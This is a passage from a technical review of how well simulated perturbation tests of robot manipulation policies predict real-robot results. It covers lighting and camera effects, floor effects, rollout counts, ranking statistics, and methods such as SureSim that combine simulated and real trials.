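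161 × 10.7^(−1/2.2) = 55.

The front camera's average brightness was 156, a 3% drop. The wrist camera's average should have fallen from 162 to about 56, but it fell to 130, a 19% drop.

The likely cause is automatic exposure and white balance, which were on in both cameras when Cowling checked them after the test. This is an inference, because the study has no run with exposure locked. The two light levels were also tested on different days, and the low-light condition replaced lamps with screened daylight, which changed the light's colour and direction as well as its brightness.

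Because of that change of colour, the supposedly unperturbed condition differed more in colour from the training data than the perturbed one did, even though its lux level matched. The front camera's images had an average saturation of 0.110 in the training recordings, 0.162 in normal light and 0.103 in low light. The policies never received dark images, so the result can't show that they tolerate them.

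A simulator that dims the lamp but keeps the exposure fixed tests a much harsher change than a robot with automatic exposure will face, so it will rank lighting too high. Cowling recommends locking the real camera's exposure, which tests the policy's own robustness. Simulating automatic exposure makes more sense for predicting how a robot that uses it will perform. Automatic exposure, real or simulated, will not remove a hard shadow or a red patch on one side of the table.

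### What varied during training

A factor usually does less harm if it varied in the training data, and this can change the order of the factors even when the scenes match. The hardware counts from Jin and colleagues allow a fairly direct check. For three of their policies, the simulated demonstrations varied the table's height by up to 3 cm, the camera's position by up to 1 cm, and one more factor. The table shows real results for placing a cup on a coaster, with 40 rollouts in the unchanged scene and 120 for each change. The last four columns show drops in points.

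| Also varied in training | Success, unchanged | Lighting | Tablecloth | New cup | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 57.5% | 15.0 | 22.5 | 28.3 | 38.3 |
| Lighting | 47.5% | 5.8 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 37.5 |
| Distractors | 52.5% | 25.8 | 29.2 | 27.5 | 30.8 |

Distractors hurt all three policies most, but the margin depended heavily on the training data. They lowered scores by 32 points more than new lighting did for the policy trained with varied lighting, but by only 5 points more for the policy trained with varied distractors. A tablecloth hurt the policy trained with varied backgrounds less than a new cup did. It hurt the other two policies more than the cup did, though by less than 2 points for one of them.

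In a twin-policy design, such differences can look like simulator errors. Xie and colleagues attributed their one clear disagreement, over background, to a difference of this kind.

Jin and colleagues' results also show that the factor that hurts a policy most may not be the most useful one to vary in training, so developers can't choose what to vary from a ranking of harm alone, even a perfect one. Policies trained without any variation succeeded in 7% of real rollouts, averaged over the five tasks and all test conditions. Varying only the distractors raised this to 8%, although distractors did the most harm. Varying only the camera position raised it to 21%, and varying only the table height, to 27%. A policy trained in simulation probably meets a slightly wrong camera angle and table height in every real rollout, including those in the "unchanged" scene, so practice with these helps everywhere.

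### Images that already disturb the policy

A simulator can also distort the ranking of perturbations if its rendered images are unfamiliar to the policy. The policy then succeeds less often even without perturbations, so the largest drop a perturbation can cause is smaller.

Li and colleagues compared their photo-matched scenes with an average over rendered rooms with varied lighting, backgrounds, distractors and table textures. On the drawer tasks, the fully trained RT-1 succeeded in 87.0% of real rollouts, 73.0% in the photo-matched scenes and 32.3% in the rendered rooms. With a baseline that low, a perturbation that lowers success by 40 points on the real robot can lower it by at most 32.3 points in the rendered rooms. The rendered rooms were also worse at ranking policies, with an average MMRV of 0.143, compared with 0.056 for the photo-matched scenes.

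Making only part of the scene realistic didn't reliably help. In another test on the drawer tasks, the team combined three kinds of matching and compared three policies with their real results:

| Photographed background | Matched drawer | Matched robot | Average gap from real success (points) | MMRV, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 27.2 | 0.087 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 32.8 | 0.087 |
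| Yes | No | No | 19.8 | 0.087 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 25.3 | 0.142 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 13.6 | 0.050 |

Adding the matched drawer to the photographed background without changing the robot's colours made both measures worse. Li and colleagues suspect that policies react badly when parts of a scene look mismatched. If so, perturbation tests have a further problem, because a new table texture in a photo-matched scene may hurt the policy partly by clashing with the rest of the image. On a real table, the same texture would share the room's light and shadows.

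Unmatched images also hurt some tasks more than others. With nothing matched, RT-1-X opened drawers in 7.4% of simulated rollouts, compared with 51.9% on the robot, but closed them in 74.1% of rollouts in both settings. Averaging the two tasks would therefore mix one where perturbations could barely lower simulated success with one where they could lower it as much as on the robot.

These ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) only score the ranking of policies. For factors, the best evidence again comes from the hardware counts of Jin and colleagues, who repeated the training of their most varied policy with cruder graphics. Its success in the real unchanged scene fell from 50% to 19%. These are its drops on the robot, averaged over five tasks:

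| Change | Trained with detailed graphics | Trained with crude graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 26.0 | 7.5 |
| Tablecloth | 11.7 | 4.8 |
| Another object of the same kind | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Lighting | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Distractors and tablecloths stayed first and second, while lighting and new objects swapped third and fourth. More importantly, all four drops for the cruder version are within 6 points of each other, so the order is much easier to get wrong. The policy in this experiment moved from rendered images to real ones, the reverse of SIMPLER's, but both faced unfamiliar images before anyone changed the scene. With the cruder graphics, the policy was already failing for that reason, so every factor looked mild.

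### A controller that moves the arm differently

The arm's response to commands can also disturb a policy. When Li and colleagues gave the simulated arm the real controller's stiffness and damping values, it didn't follow the real arm's path and missed a can that the real arm had picked up in the recorded demonstration. Fitting the values to recordings fixed this. They then tried two worse settings and measured how well the simulator ranked policies on the can task.

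| Controller setting | Path error | MMRV, policies |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to recordings | 0.131 | 0.031 |
| Worse setting 1 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
| Worse setting 2 | 0.432 | 0.100 |

Tripling the path error tripled the MMRV, but changing the can's mass or the gripper's friction did not affect it. The MMRV was 0.031 for every tested combination of masses from 10 to 80 g and friction coefficients from 0.25 to 2.0, even though success rates changed by up to 15%. It was almost as stable for the drawers, at 0.055 for five of six levels of joint friction and 0.105 for the sixth.

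A poor simulated controller probably doesn't affect all the factors equally. Changing the lighting doesn't change how the arm has to move, but moving an object may force the arm into a part of its range where the simulated joints lag behind. Simulation would then overstate the harm from object pose and get lighting roughly right. The ablation can't test this because it compares policies in a single scene. Repeating SIMPLER's five-factor test with the two worse controller settings, and with object pose added as a factor, would test it without a robot.

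Physics also seems to matter less than images when a policy is trained in simulation and tested on real robots. Jin and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator with almost no friction and with gravity at 0.05 m/s², about half a percent of its real value. It succeeded in 30% of real tests on average, compared with 38% for a policy trained with normal physics and 15% for one trained with normal physics but crude graphics. Unrealistic physics might have hurt more on tasks that involve throwing or pouring than on the two tested, pressing a bell and stacking two bowls.

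### Floors and ceilings

A success rate near 0% or 100% hides which factors hurt a policy most, whatever the cause of that rate. Suppose a factor halves the odds of success (successes divided by failures). A policy that starts at 50% falls to 33%, a loss of 17 points. One that starts at 95% loses about 4.5 points and one that starts at 5% loses about 2.4, so the measured harm from the same factor can differ about sevenfold.

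This can reverse the ranking of two factors when they are tested on tasks with different baselines. A second factor that divides the odds of success by four lowers a policy's success rate from 95% to 83%, a loss of 12 points. If one team tests that factor on a task with a 95% baseline and another tests the weaker factor on a task with a 50% baseline, the weaker factor will look worse by 5 points.

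In THE COLOSSEUM, the R3M and MVP policies each scored 0% without any perturbation on 15 of the 20 tasks, so their sensitivity to perturbations can be measured only on the other five. Closing a box accounts for more than half of R3M's unperturbed successes, but Pumacay and colleagues list no result for that task under new lighting. If their average counted the missing result as a failure, lighting would look much more harmful to R3M than it was.

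*RoboLab* has the same problem with π0, which succeeded in only 5% of rollouts over the full benchmark. In the perturbation test, π0 scored 0% with added shadows and 70% in dim light. We can't tell whether shadows hurt it or dim light helped it without knowing its score in the same two scenes under normal light. π0.5 scored 100% with both shadows and overexposure, so its results can't be used to determine which of the two hurts it more.

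Changing only the physics engine can cut a policy's success rate by more than half. When Li and colleagues moved their rendered can task from SAPIEN, their usual simulator, to Isaac Sim, the fully trained RT-1's success fell from 89.8% to 41.0%. The five policies' simulated results still correlated well with their real results (Pearson 0.97). That is good enough for choosing a policy, but in a factor test, RT-1's success could drop by at most 41.0 percentage points in Isaac Sim, compared with 89.8 in SAPIEN.

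### Is lighting really one of the worst factors?

Studies disagree most sharply about lighting. Pumacay and colleagues list it among the three most harmful factors in simulation, but Jin and colleagues found it the least harmful on hardware. *RoboLab*, also in simulation, reports 90 to 100% success under new lighting, even when the intensity changed by a factor of 500.

Part of the conflict comes from how the studies summarise their results. The range in *RoboLab* fits only π0.5, since π0-FAST fell to 70% in dim light and π0 failed almost completely in three of the four lighting tests. And in THE COLOSSEUM, lighting isn't among the top three for either of the two policies with enough successes to lose. Seven factors apply to all 20 of its tasks, and these are the absolute drops in points, calculated from the published success rates (a negative number is a gain):

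| Factor | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 7.4 | 24.8 |
| Object colour | 10.5 | 17.6 |
| Table texture | 11.3 | −1.6 |
| Table colour | 4.1 | 13.6 |
| Lighting | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Background texture | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| Camera pose | −1.8 | 1.4 |

Lighting comes fourth for both. The paper's overall ranking uses percentage changes and also includes the weaker policies, which probably moved lighting up.

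The size of the harm is also similar to what real robots show:

| Study | Setting | Policy | Success, normal light | Success, new light | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumacay and colleagues | Simulated | PerAct | 34.5% | 29.1% | 5.4 | 16% |
| Pumacay and colleagues | Simulated | RVT | 43.6% | 34.0% | 9.6 | 22% |
| Xie and colleagues | Real | RT-1 | 91.7% | 83.3% | 8.3 | 9% |
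| *RoboSnap* | Real | π0.5, real data only | 32.7% | 26.3% | 6.4 | 20% |
| Jin and colleagues | Real | OpenVLA-OFT | 50.0% | 44.8% | 5.2 | 10% |
| Cowling | Real | Four policies | 50.0% | 47.5% | 2.5 | 5% |

Every drop from lighting changes is below 10 points, and the simulated drops aren't unusually large or small. Lighting's rank also depends on how much the other factors hurt. PerAct and RVT work in three dimensions, so moving the camera barely hurts them. Lighting therefore ranks one place higher for them than it would for a policy that works directly on ordinary images, even though it is no more harmful.

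Differences between policies explain much of the remaining disagreement. *RoboLab* tested all three policies under the same simulated lights, and their success in dim or strongly shadowed scenes ranged from 0 to 100%. PerAct's training data had no varied lighting, whereas π0.5's included a great variety of rooms. The comparison can't separate the effect of training data from that of architecture or pretraining, and π0's results are partly a floor effect.

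Severity probably contributes as well. Pumacay and colleagues drew the red, green and blue strength of the lights at random between 0 and 0.5. If the draws were independent and uniform, the strongest colour was at least twice as strong as the weakest in three quarters of cases (1 − (1/2)² = 3/4), which gives a clear tint. This was therefore mostly a test of coloured light, which overlaps with the changes of object colour that hurt PerAct so much.

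The evidence that real cameras reduce the harm from lighting changes is weaker. Cowling suggests that automatic exposure and white balance may partly explain why lighting appears more harmful in simulated benchmarks than in real tests, and the dim-room result makes this plausible for brightness. But when Pumacay and colleagues shone a colour-changing spotlight on their real table, success there was within 5 points of success in its simulated twin. The baselines were almost 7 points apart, so the drops could still differ by up to 12 points, but it seems unlikely that the real camera helped much in this test. White balance can correct a tint over the whole image much better than a coloured spot.

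The 500-fold change in light in *RoboLab* also calls for caution. With fixed exposure, a 500-fold fall in light would reduce an average pixel value of 160 to about 10, which is almost black. π0.5 still succeeded in 90% of dim rollouts, which suggests that the range extended both above and below the normal level, or that the renderer compensated for part of the change. Average pixel values for each lighting condition would settle this. Publishing them for both simulated and real images would also let readers compare the brightness of the images the policies received, instead of the light in the room.

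## How many real trials a factor ranking needs

Many of the real-robot drops in success rate in earlier sections differ by only a few points, which can be a difference of one or two rollouts. If the real ranking is partly due to chance, a simulator can disagree with it and still be right, or match it by luck. The published counts are enough to estimate how much of a ranking would stay the same if the test were repeated.

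### The error in a success rate

Score each rollout 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, one score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured success rate and the true one, is the square root:

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n ).

For two independent rates the variances add, so the difference between them has a standard error of

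√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Two factors tested on the same policy share an unperturbed success rate, so the difference between their drops equals the difference between their perturbed success rates.

On Google's robot, Xie and colleagues recorded about 20 successes in 24 rollouts under new lighting and 29 in 36 with new distractors. The difference is 2.8 points, and its standard error is

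√( 0.833 × 0.167/24 + 0.806 × 0.194/36 ) = 0.101,

or 10 points. These are the results for each neighbouring pair in their real ranking:

| Milder factor | More harmful factor | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Lighting | 5.6 | 9.2 | 0.6 |
| Lighting | Distractors | 2.8 | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| Distractors | Table texture | 27.8 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| Table texture | Camera pose | 6.9 | 13.1 | 0.5 |

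Only the gap between distractors and table texture is clearly larger than its error. This fits the earlier split into a mild group (background, lighting, distractors) and a harmful group (table texture, camera pose), with no reliable order within either.

Even the gap between the two groups needs some care, because five factors give ten pairs, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that one will look different by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by requiring the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. All six comparisons between the two groups pass, the last of them narrowly (0.009 against a limit of 0.010). A common variant of the test, which assumes equal rates when it estimates the standard error, gives 0.012 for table texture against distractors and 0.015 against lighting, and neither passes. These rollouts probably can't support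 a ranking finer than the two groups.

If the measured rates were exactly the true ones, repeating the whole robot test at the same size would give the same order of five factors only about one time in four, by a normal approximation. Even a perfect simulator would therefore disagree with the robot's ranking most of the time, so Factor World's different ranking of background in simulation and on the robot is weak evidence against the simulator.

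It is also unclear whether the mild factors did any harm. The unperturbed success rate of 91.7% probably comes from 12 rollouts, which would give it a standard error of 8 points. The 8.3-point drop under new lighting would then have a standard error of 11 points.

### Rollouts that resemble each other

These formulas assume that every rollout is independent, which is a simplification. The 36 table-texture rollouts used three patterned papers, with 12 rollouts on each. If one pattern is unusually confusing, all 12 suffer together. With m rollouts per pattern and a correlation of c between rollouts on the same pattern, the variance grows by a factor of

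1 + (m − 1)c.

For m = 12 and a modest c of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, which makes the standard error 45% larger. If the same applied to the three sets of distractors, the gap between distractors and table texture would shrink from 2.6 standard errors to 1.8. Using the same six objects in every condition reduces the standard error of the gap, since differences in difficulty between objects partly cancel. The published percentages don't show which effect was larger.

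### The same test, ten minutes later

Cowling could observe this noise directly because an operator mistakenly ran the low-light test of Diffusion Policy twice, ten minutes apart. This happened in the study where dimming the room barely changed the camera images. Each block of ten rollouts used the same ten ball placements, and the light was similar (51 and 59 lux).

The policy scored 7 out of 10 both times, but the two blocks agreed on success or failure at only 6 of the 10 placements. Two unrelated blocks with these scores would agree at

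10 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 5.8

placements on average. Ten pairs are too few to show that placement doesn't matter. Across the main comparison, in fact, outcomes in normal and low light matched at 29 of 40 combinations of policy and placement, against 23.6 expected by chance.

The identical totals were partly luck. If each rollout has an independent 70% chance of success, two blocks of ten get the same score about one time in five, and nearly half the time they differ by at least two successes, or 20 percentage points, even though nothing has changed. Cowling also calculated how often a standard test would detect a real fall in the success rate from 70% to 40%. The test would detect it 12% of the time with 10 rollouts per condition and 72% of the time with 40.

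Results from the same test on different days can differ by far more than chance would explain. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, the policy failed in all eight rollouts from the same arrangements. If the true success rate were 65%, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 4,400 tries. If the team had also introduced a new tablecloth that week, it would have seemed to cause the failures. Formulas for sampling error don't account for such changes between days, so researchers have to repeat the unperturbed test alongside the perturbed ones.

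### Matching by luck

Two short rankings can easily agree by chance. A random ranking of n factors matches the real robot's ranking exactly with probability 1/n!, which is 1 in 6 for three factors, 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five.

Testing several simulators raises the odds. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, REALM matched the real order of four categories, but the team also tried VLA-Arena on the same four and SIMPLER on three of them. If all three had ranked at random, the chance of at least one perfect match would have been

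1 − (23/24) × (23/24) × (5/6) = 0.23.

REALM's match is still better evidence than this suggests, because it also got the most harmful category right for each policy.

Researchers often avoid short lists of factors by putting every combination of policy, task and factor into one scatter plot. With so many points the p-value is usually tiny, but it only rules out a correlation of zero, as in REALM's hardware check. In the first invented example, Simulator A reverses the order of the factors in every case, yet its correlation over eight points is 0.93 (p < 0.001) because results vary much more between tasks and policies than between factors.

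A test of the factor order must shuffle only the factor labels on the simulated results, using the same shuffle for every policy and task. The p-value is the share of all possible arrangements that match the real-robot results at least as well as the original does. With two factors there are only two arrangements, so p can't be lower than 0.5. The minimum is 0.17 with three factors and 0.008 with five. More policies, tasks and rollouts make each factor's average steadier, but they can't lower the minimum p-value.

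### Running and analysing the test

Before any rollout, a team decides which factors to test, how large to make each change, and what counts as success. If it chose the severity afterwards, it could put a factor almost anywhere in the ranking. The choice of score matters too. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four policies on a real arm and found that four reasonable ways of scoring the same rollouts put three different policies first.

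Every condition should use the same starting positions. The TRI LBM Team (2025) did this for policies at Toyota Research Institute in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. For each starting arrangement, the evaluator matched the live camera view to a stored image, then ran every policy once in random order, without knowing which was which, before moving to the next arrangement.

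A factor test can follow most of this procedure, comparing conditions instead of policies. Changing the lamps or recalibrating a camera after every rollout would be slow, so a reasonable compromise is to run a short block of rollouts for each condition, shuffle the order of the blocks, and include an unperturbed block in each session. The evaluator can't be blinded to a visible change such as a new tablecloth, so a written definition of success matters more.

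Resampling the results (a bootstrap) then gives an interval for each factor's rank:

1. Draw tasks at random from the tested ones, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as before.
2. Within each drawn task, draw starting positions in the same way, keeping the results for all conditions at a position together.
3. Recalculate each factor's drop and rank the factors.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each factor's ranks.

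Resampling whole tasks matters because rollouts on the same task resemble each other. Arkhangelskiy resamples whole episodes for the same reason, since treating each pick within an episode as independent makes the intervals too narrow. The method works poorly when there are few groups to resample, a problem that *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) notes for similar methods. A study with three or four tasks can describe those tasks but provides little evidence of how the factors would rank on others.

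Resampling only individual rollouts from Xie and colleagues' counts would place background, lighting and distractors anywhere from first to third mildest, and table texture and camera pose fourth or fifth. The published ranking should show those ties, as the TRI LBM Team does by giving policies a shared letter when a test can't distinguish them. Each test should compare a pair of factors using the difference between them, because their separate intervals can overlap even when that difference is clear. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark of robots controlled by AI agents, combines paired tests grouped by task with Holm's correction, and the same combination would suit factors.

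A ranking that doesn't allow ties can mislead even after thousands of rollouts. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves policies tied until the evidence separates them, and keeps the chance of any wrong ordering below a chosen limit, here 10%. After 5,106 real rollouts of seven policies, it left five tied at the top, with two weaker ones below. The leaderboard method used for comparison ranked all seven, but its order within the top five changed between 2,450 and 5,106 rollouts. Mild perturbation factors are likely to be similarly hard to rank.

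### Separating a 10-point drop from a 20-point drop

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of unperturbed rollouts, 70% under factor A and 60% under factor B. To call the difference real at the usual 5% level, a team has to measure a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of measuring one that large, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors bigger, or 2.8 in all. Setting 0.10 equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

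n = 2.8² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.10² = 353

rollouts per factor. *Physical AI* (2026) gives about 356 for the same two rates. Five factors would take 1,765 rollouts, or 32 hours at the pace reported in *RoboDojo*, before any time for changing the setup. Applying the strictest correction for ten comparisons raises the number to about 600 per factor.

Matched starting positions reduce the cost. The number of pairs then depends on how often the two conditions give different outcomes from the same position. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey that proposes a testing protocol, assumes 30% and notes that published work doesn't report this rate. Cowling's data give one rough estimate, since outcomes differed in 11 of 40 pairs, or 28%. With Abuelsamen's 30%, the requirements are:

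| Gap between the two drops | Rollouts per factor, unmatched | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,372 | 940 |
| 10 points | 353 | 234 |
| 20 points | 91 | 57 |

The unmatched column keeps factor A at 70%. Each pair is two rollouts, one per factor, so matching reduces the number of rollouts by about a third in each row. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed. Current practice uses far fewer rollouts than these. In Arkhangelskiy's survey of 13 papers on real-robot policies, 10 to 20 rollouts per condition was typical, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

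Abuelsamen proposes 40 rollouts per factor for a rough ranking, but 101 per factor plus 101 unperturbed before claiming that a particular factor hurt the policy. With 40 unmatched rollouts each, factors A and B would be ranked in the right order about 83% of the time. A ranking this accurate is good enough for choosing which factor to study next, but it is a poor reference for judging a simulator, because the real trials could put about one pair in six in the wrong order.

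Teams can also stop early when the answer is clear. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, they multiply it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₀ and r₁ are the results under the two conditions, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight set from earlier results. If condition 1 is no better than condition 0, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row that favour condition 1 would be enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 26.

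The method can use partial-credit scores, which often separate two conditions sooner than success-or-failure scores do. In tests on existing robot data, it needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than standard fixed-size tests. Snyder and colleagues developed it mainly to compare policies, but they note that it also applies to one policy under two conditions. It may reduce testing time less when comparing factors, because changing the scene usually takes longer than loading another policy.

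## When simulated perturbation tests can replace real ones

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER to predict real results, but they write that their "goal is not to completely replace real-world evaluations", because a simulator will always be an imperfect proxy. They wanted a quick signal that helps developers improve a policy. For that, better policies have to score higher in simulation, but the scores don't have to match the real ones. Other decisions need more than a correct ranking of policies, and some need a different kind of agreement between simulated and real results.

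### Finding the factors that deserve real trials

A team that uses simulation to shortlist factors for real trials needs the simulated and real rankings to agree, mainly near the top. If simulation exaggerates a factor's harm, the team wastes a few hours of robot time. Underestimating the harm is worse, because a factor that looks harmless in simulation may never get a real trial.

The evidence is strongest for using simulation to shortlist which perturbations to test on the robot. In most of the paired studies, the most harmful factor in simulation was also the most harmful on the robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports an exception, in which the VLA-Arena simulation ranked new layouts as more harmful than unseen objects, but unseen objects were the worst on the robot. Testing VLA-Arena's top two categories on hardware would still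 have found the worst one, so a shortlist should include more than the top factor. The evidence for skipping hardware tests of everything below the shortlist is much weaker.

Choosing the real trials carefully can also reduce how many are needed. Liao and colleagues replayed their full set of real π0 trials to compare ways of choosing which ones to run. Their method starts with 30 random trials, fits a statistical model that predicts the policy's score in untested conditions, and repeatedly picks the trial that should improve the model most. It typically matched the accuracy of 100 random trials with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

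Object position (moved by about 15 cm) mattered most for π0, the camera (about 76 cm) slightly less and table height (2.5 cm) least.

### Choosing the more robust of two policies

A team choosing a policy for a dim warehouse needs the one that succeeds more often in dim light, even if its success rate drops more than another policy's does when the light dims, so the simulator has to rank the policies correctly in dim light. If the team instead wants the policy whose success rate drops least, the simulator also has to get the differences between the policies' unperturbed success rates roughly right.

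In the rankings published in *A Practical Recipe*, simulated tests in REALM put 31 of 40 pairs of policies in the same order as tests on the real robot, counted over the four categories of perturbation. The order matched for 30 of 40 pairs in VLA-Arena and 20 of 30 in SIMPLER, compared with half expected from guessing. π0.5, which ranked first in REALM, was also the best policy on the robot in three of the four categories.

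*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found similar agreement between SIMPLER's environments and published real results for five policy checkpoints (saved versions). Kendall's τ, the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of misordered ones, was 0.60, which means eight of the ten pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The MMRV was 0.064, so the checkpoints in the worse of the two misordered pairs differed by 8 to 16 percentage points in success rate on the real robot.

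*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reports a perfect match between simulation and the real robot. Hickok ran four VLAs and a language-model agent on an SO-101 arm and in a simulated copy, with the same weights and the same 45 starting layouts. None of the five had trained on real data from his setup.

| Policy | Simulated successes | Real successes | Simulated minus real (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 20 |
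| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 9 |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, partly by luck, since the two weakest were one success apart on the robot. None of this involved matched perturbations, and there is less evidence for single factors. SIMPLER correctly predicted that a new arm texture would hurt Octo-Base more than RT-1-X, but that is only one pair of policies. Simulation is good enough to rule out a policy that is far behind under a given shift. For two close policies, a team should run side-by-side real trials, which the stopping rule from Snyder and colleagues can keep short.

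### Tracking one policy through development

Developers who test every new version of a policy in simulation need the simulation to rank the versions in the right order, which is the use Li and colleagues had in mind. *DREAM* (2026) tested this with checkpoints that differed in the amount of training data and the random seed, for three kinds of policy on two tasks. Success in the reconstructed scenes was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case, but simulated and real tests agreed on how the policies compared. A gap that steady matters little when developers only need to know whether a new version is better than the last one.

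Those tests had no perturbations. To track robustness, simulated and real tests must also agree on how a policy's sensitivity changes from version to version, and hardly anyone has checked that. SIMPLER's comparison of RT-1 with and without augmentation comes closest, but it is unclear which real results belong to which version. Using the same simulator for training and testing is also risky, because too much fine-tuning in REALM made its factor profile less accurate. A team that repeatedly selects versions by their simulated score should expect the agreement to weaken, and should run some real trials at each major release.

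### Stating a real success rate under a shift

A simulated test can support a claim such as "this policy succeeds 70% of the time with the camera 10 cm out of place" only if the simulated success rate is accurate, and it usually isn't. Hickok's simulator overestimated success by 9 to 31 percentage points, while *DREAM*'s reconstructions and the Veo video model underestimated it. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't correct the error, because the error in Hickok's table is more than three times as large for π0.5 as for MolmoAct2.

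Yang and colleagues propose reporting the probability that real success exceeds a chosen threshold, given the simulated result. This probability suits a deployment decision well, but calculating it requires real trials to establish how simulated and real results relate. Simulation therefore can't replace real trials for this decision, though it can sometimes reduce the number needed.

### SureSim: correcting a large simulated average

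*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) introduces SureSim, a method for combining many simulated trials with a few real ones. It has five steps:

1. Define the range of scenes that the claim should cover, and draw a large number of scenes from it at random.
2. Build a simulated copy of every scene and run the policy in each.
3. Pick n of the scenes at random and run the policy there on the robot too. These are the matched pairs.
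4. Average the real-minus-simulated difference over the pairs, and add it to the average of all the simulated results.
5. Calculate an interval for the real success rate.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 30 of 50 real trials with a moved camera (60%) and in 35 of the 50 matching simulated trials (70%). It succeeds in 66% of all 1,050 simulated trials. In the matched trials, the real success rate is 10 points lower than the simulated one, so subtracting 10 points from 66% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

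To build a confidence interval, SureSim keeps a running score of how strongly the data contradict each possible success rate. The interval contains the rates whose score stays below a limit. Unlike the usual normal approximation, this method guarantees the stated coverage even with few trials, but it produces wider intervals.

A correction for simulator error applies only to the condition in which the error was measured. Simulators are less accurate for some factors than others, so the average error in the unchanged scene can't correct a simulated result under new lighting. A team that wants corrected rates for five factors needs matched simulated and real trials for all five.

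The SureSim team tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and drew extra simulated objects from a library of more than 2,100. They evaluated two policies, a Diffusion Policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π0 fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object into a box. Scores included partial credit, and each test used 60 matched pairs.

| | Diffusion Policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
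|---|---|---|---|
| Real average score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation within pairs | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real-minus-simulated differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

For the Diffusion Policy, SureSim's 90% interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real results alone. Each pair compares simulated and real averages over five starting positions, so the 60 pairs took 300 real rollouts. Averaging removes some of the random variation in both results, so the correlation between single rollouts would probably be lower than 0.70.

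Simulation did not help in the last column. The team had left out the hardest starting position, and π0 succeeded almost every time from the others, so there was hardly any variation to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, so subtracting the simulated results added noise. This may be common for mild perturbations of a strong policy. It also matters less in those cases, because a few real trials give a narrow interval when nearly all of them succeed.

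The extra objects can also bias the estimate. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.82 on the copies of real objects and 0.77 on the library objects, which lowers the corrected estimate to about 0.78, from a real average of 0.83. SureSim's guarantee assumes that both sets of objects come from the same population. If the library objects are harder, the interval applies to a harder test than the one run on the robot.

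### How much a real trial gains

The gain depends on whether the simulator predicts individual trials. For the 50 pairs in the example above, two more hypothetical simulators could each produce 35 successes, but in different pairs.

| | Simulator F | Simulator G |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both settings | 30 | 21 |
| Success only in simulation | 5 | 14 |
| Success only on the robot | 0 | 9 |
| Failure in both | 15 | 6 |
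| Correlation within pairs | 0.80 | 0 |
| 50 real trials are worth, as in SureSim | 133 | 27 |
| 50 real trials are worth, with the best weighting | 140 | 50 |

The simulated averages are identical. If the same held for every policy, F and G would have exactly the same correlation between policy averages, and a paper that reported only this correlation could not tell them apart. But F makes the real trials worth nearly three times as many, and G makes them worth less or leaves them unchanged. (The last two rows assume unlimited simulated trials.)

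The best weighting comes from an older statistical method, control variates, which Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied to robots. Let yᵢ and sᵢ be the real and simulated results of pair i, and s̄ the average over many more simulated trials. The estimate is

(1/n) · Σ(yᵢ − w·sᵢ) + w·s̄.

SureSim sets w to 1. The best choice is the correlation ρ within pairs, multiplied by the standard deviation of the real results and divided by that of the simulated ones. With unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is then (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the real results. Real trials alone give σ²/n, so n real trials are worth

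n / (1 − ρ²).

That is 1.3 times as many at ρ = 0.5, twice as many at 0.7 and 5.3 times as many at 0.9. If w is fixed at 1 and the spread is equal in both settings, there is no gain unless ρ exceeds 0.5.

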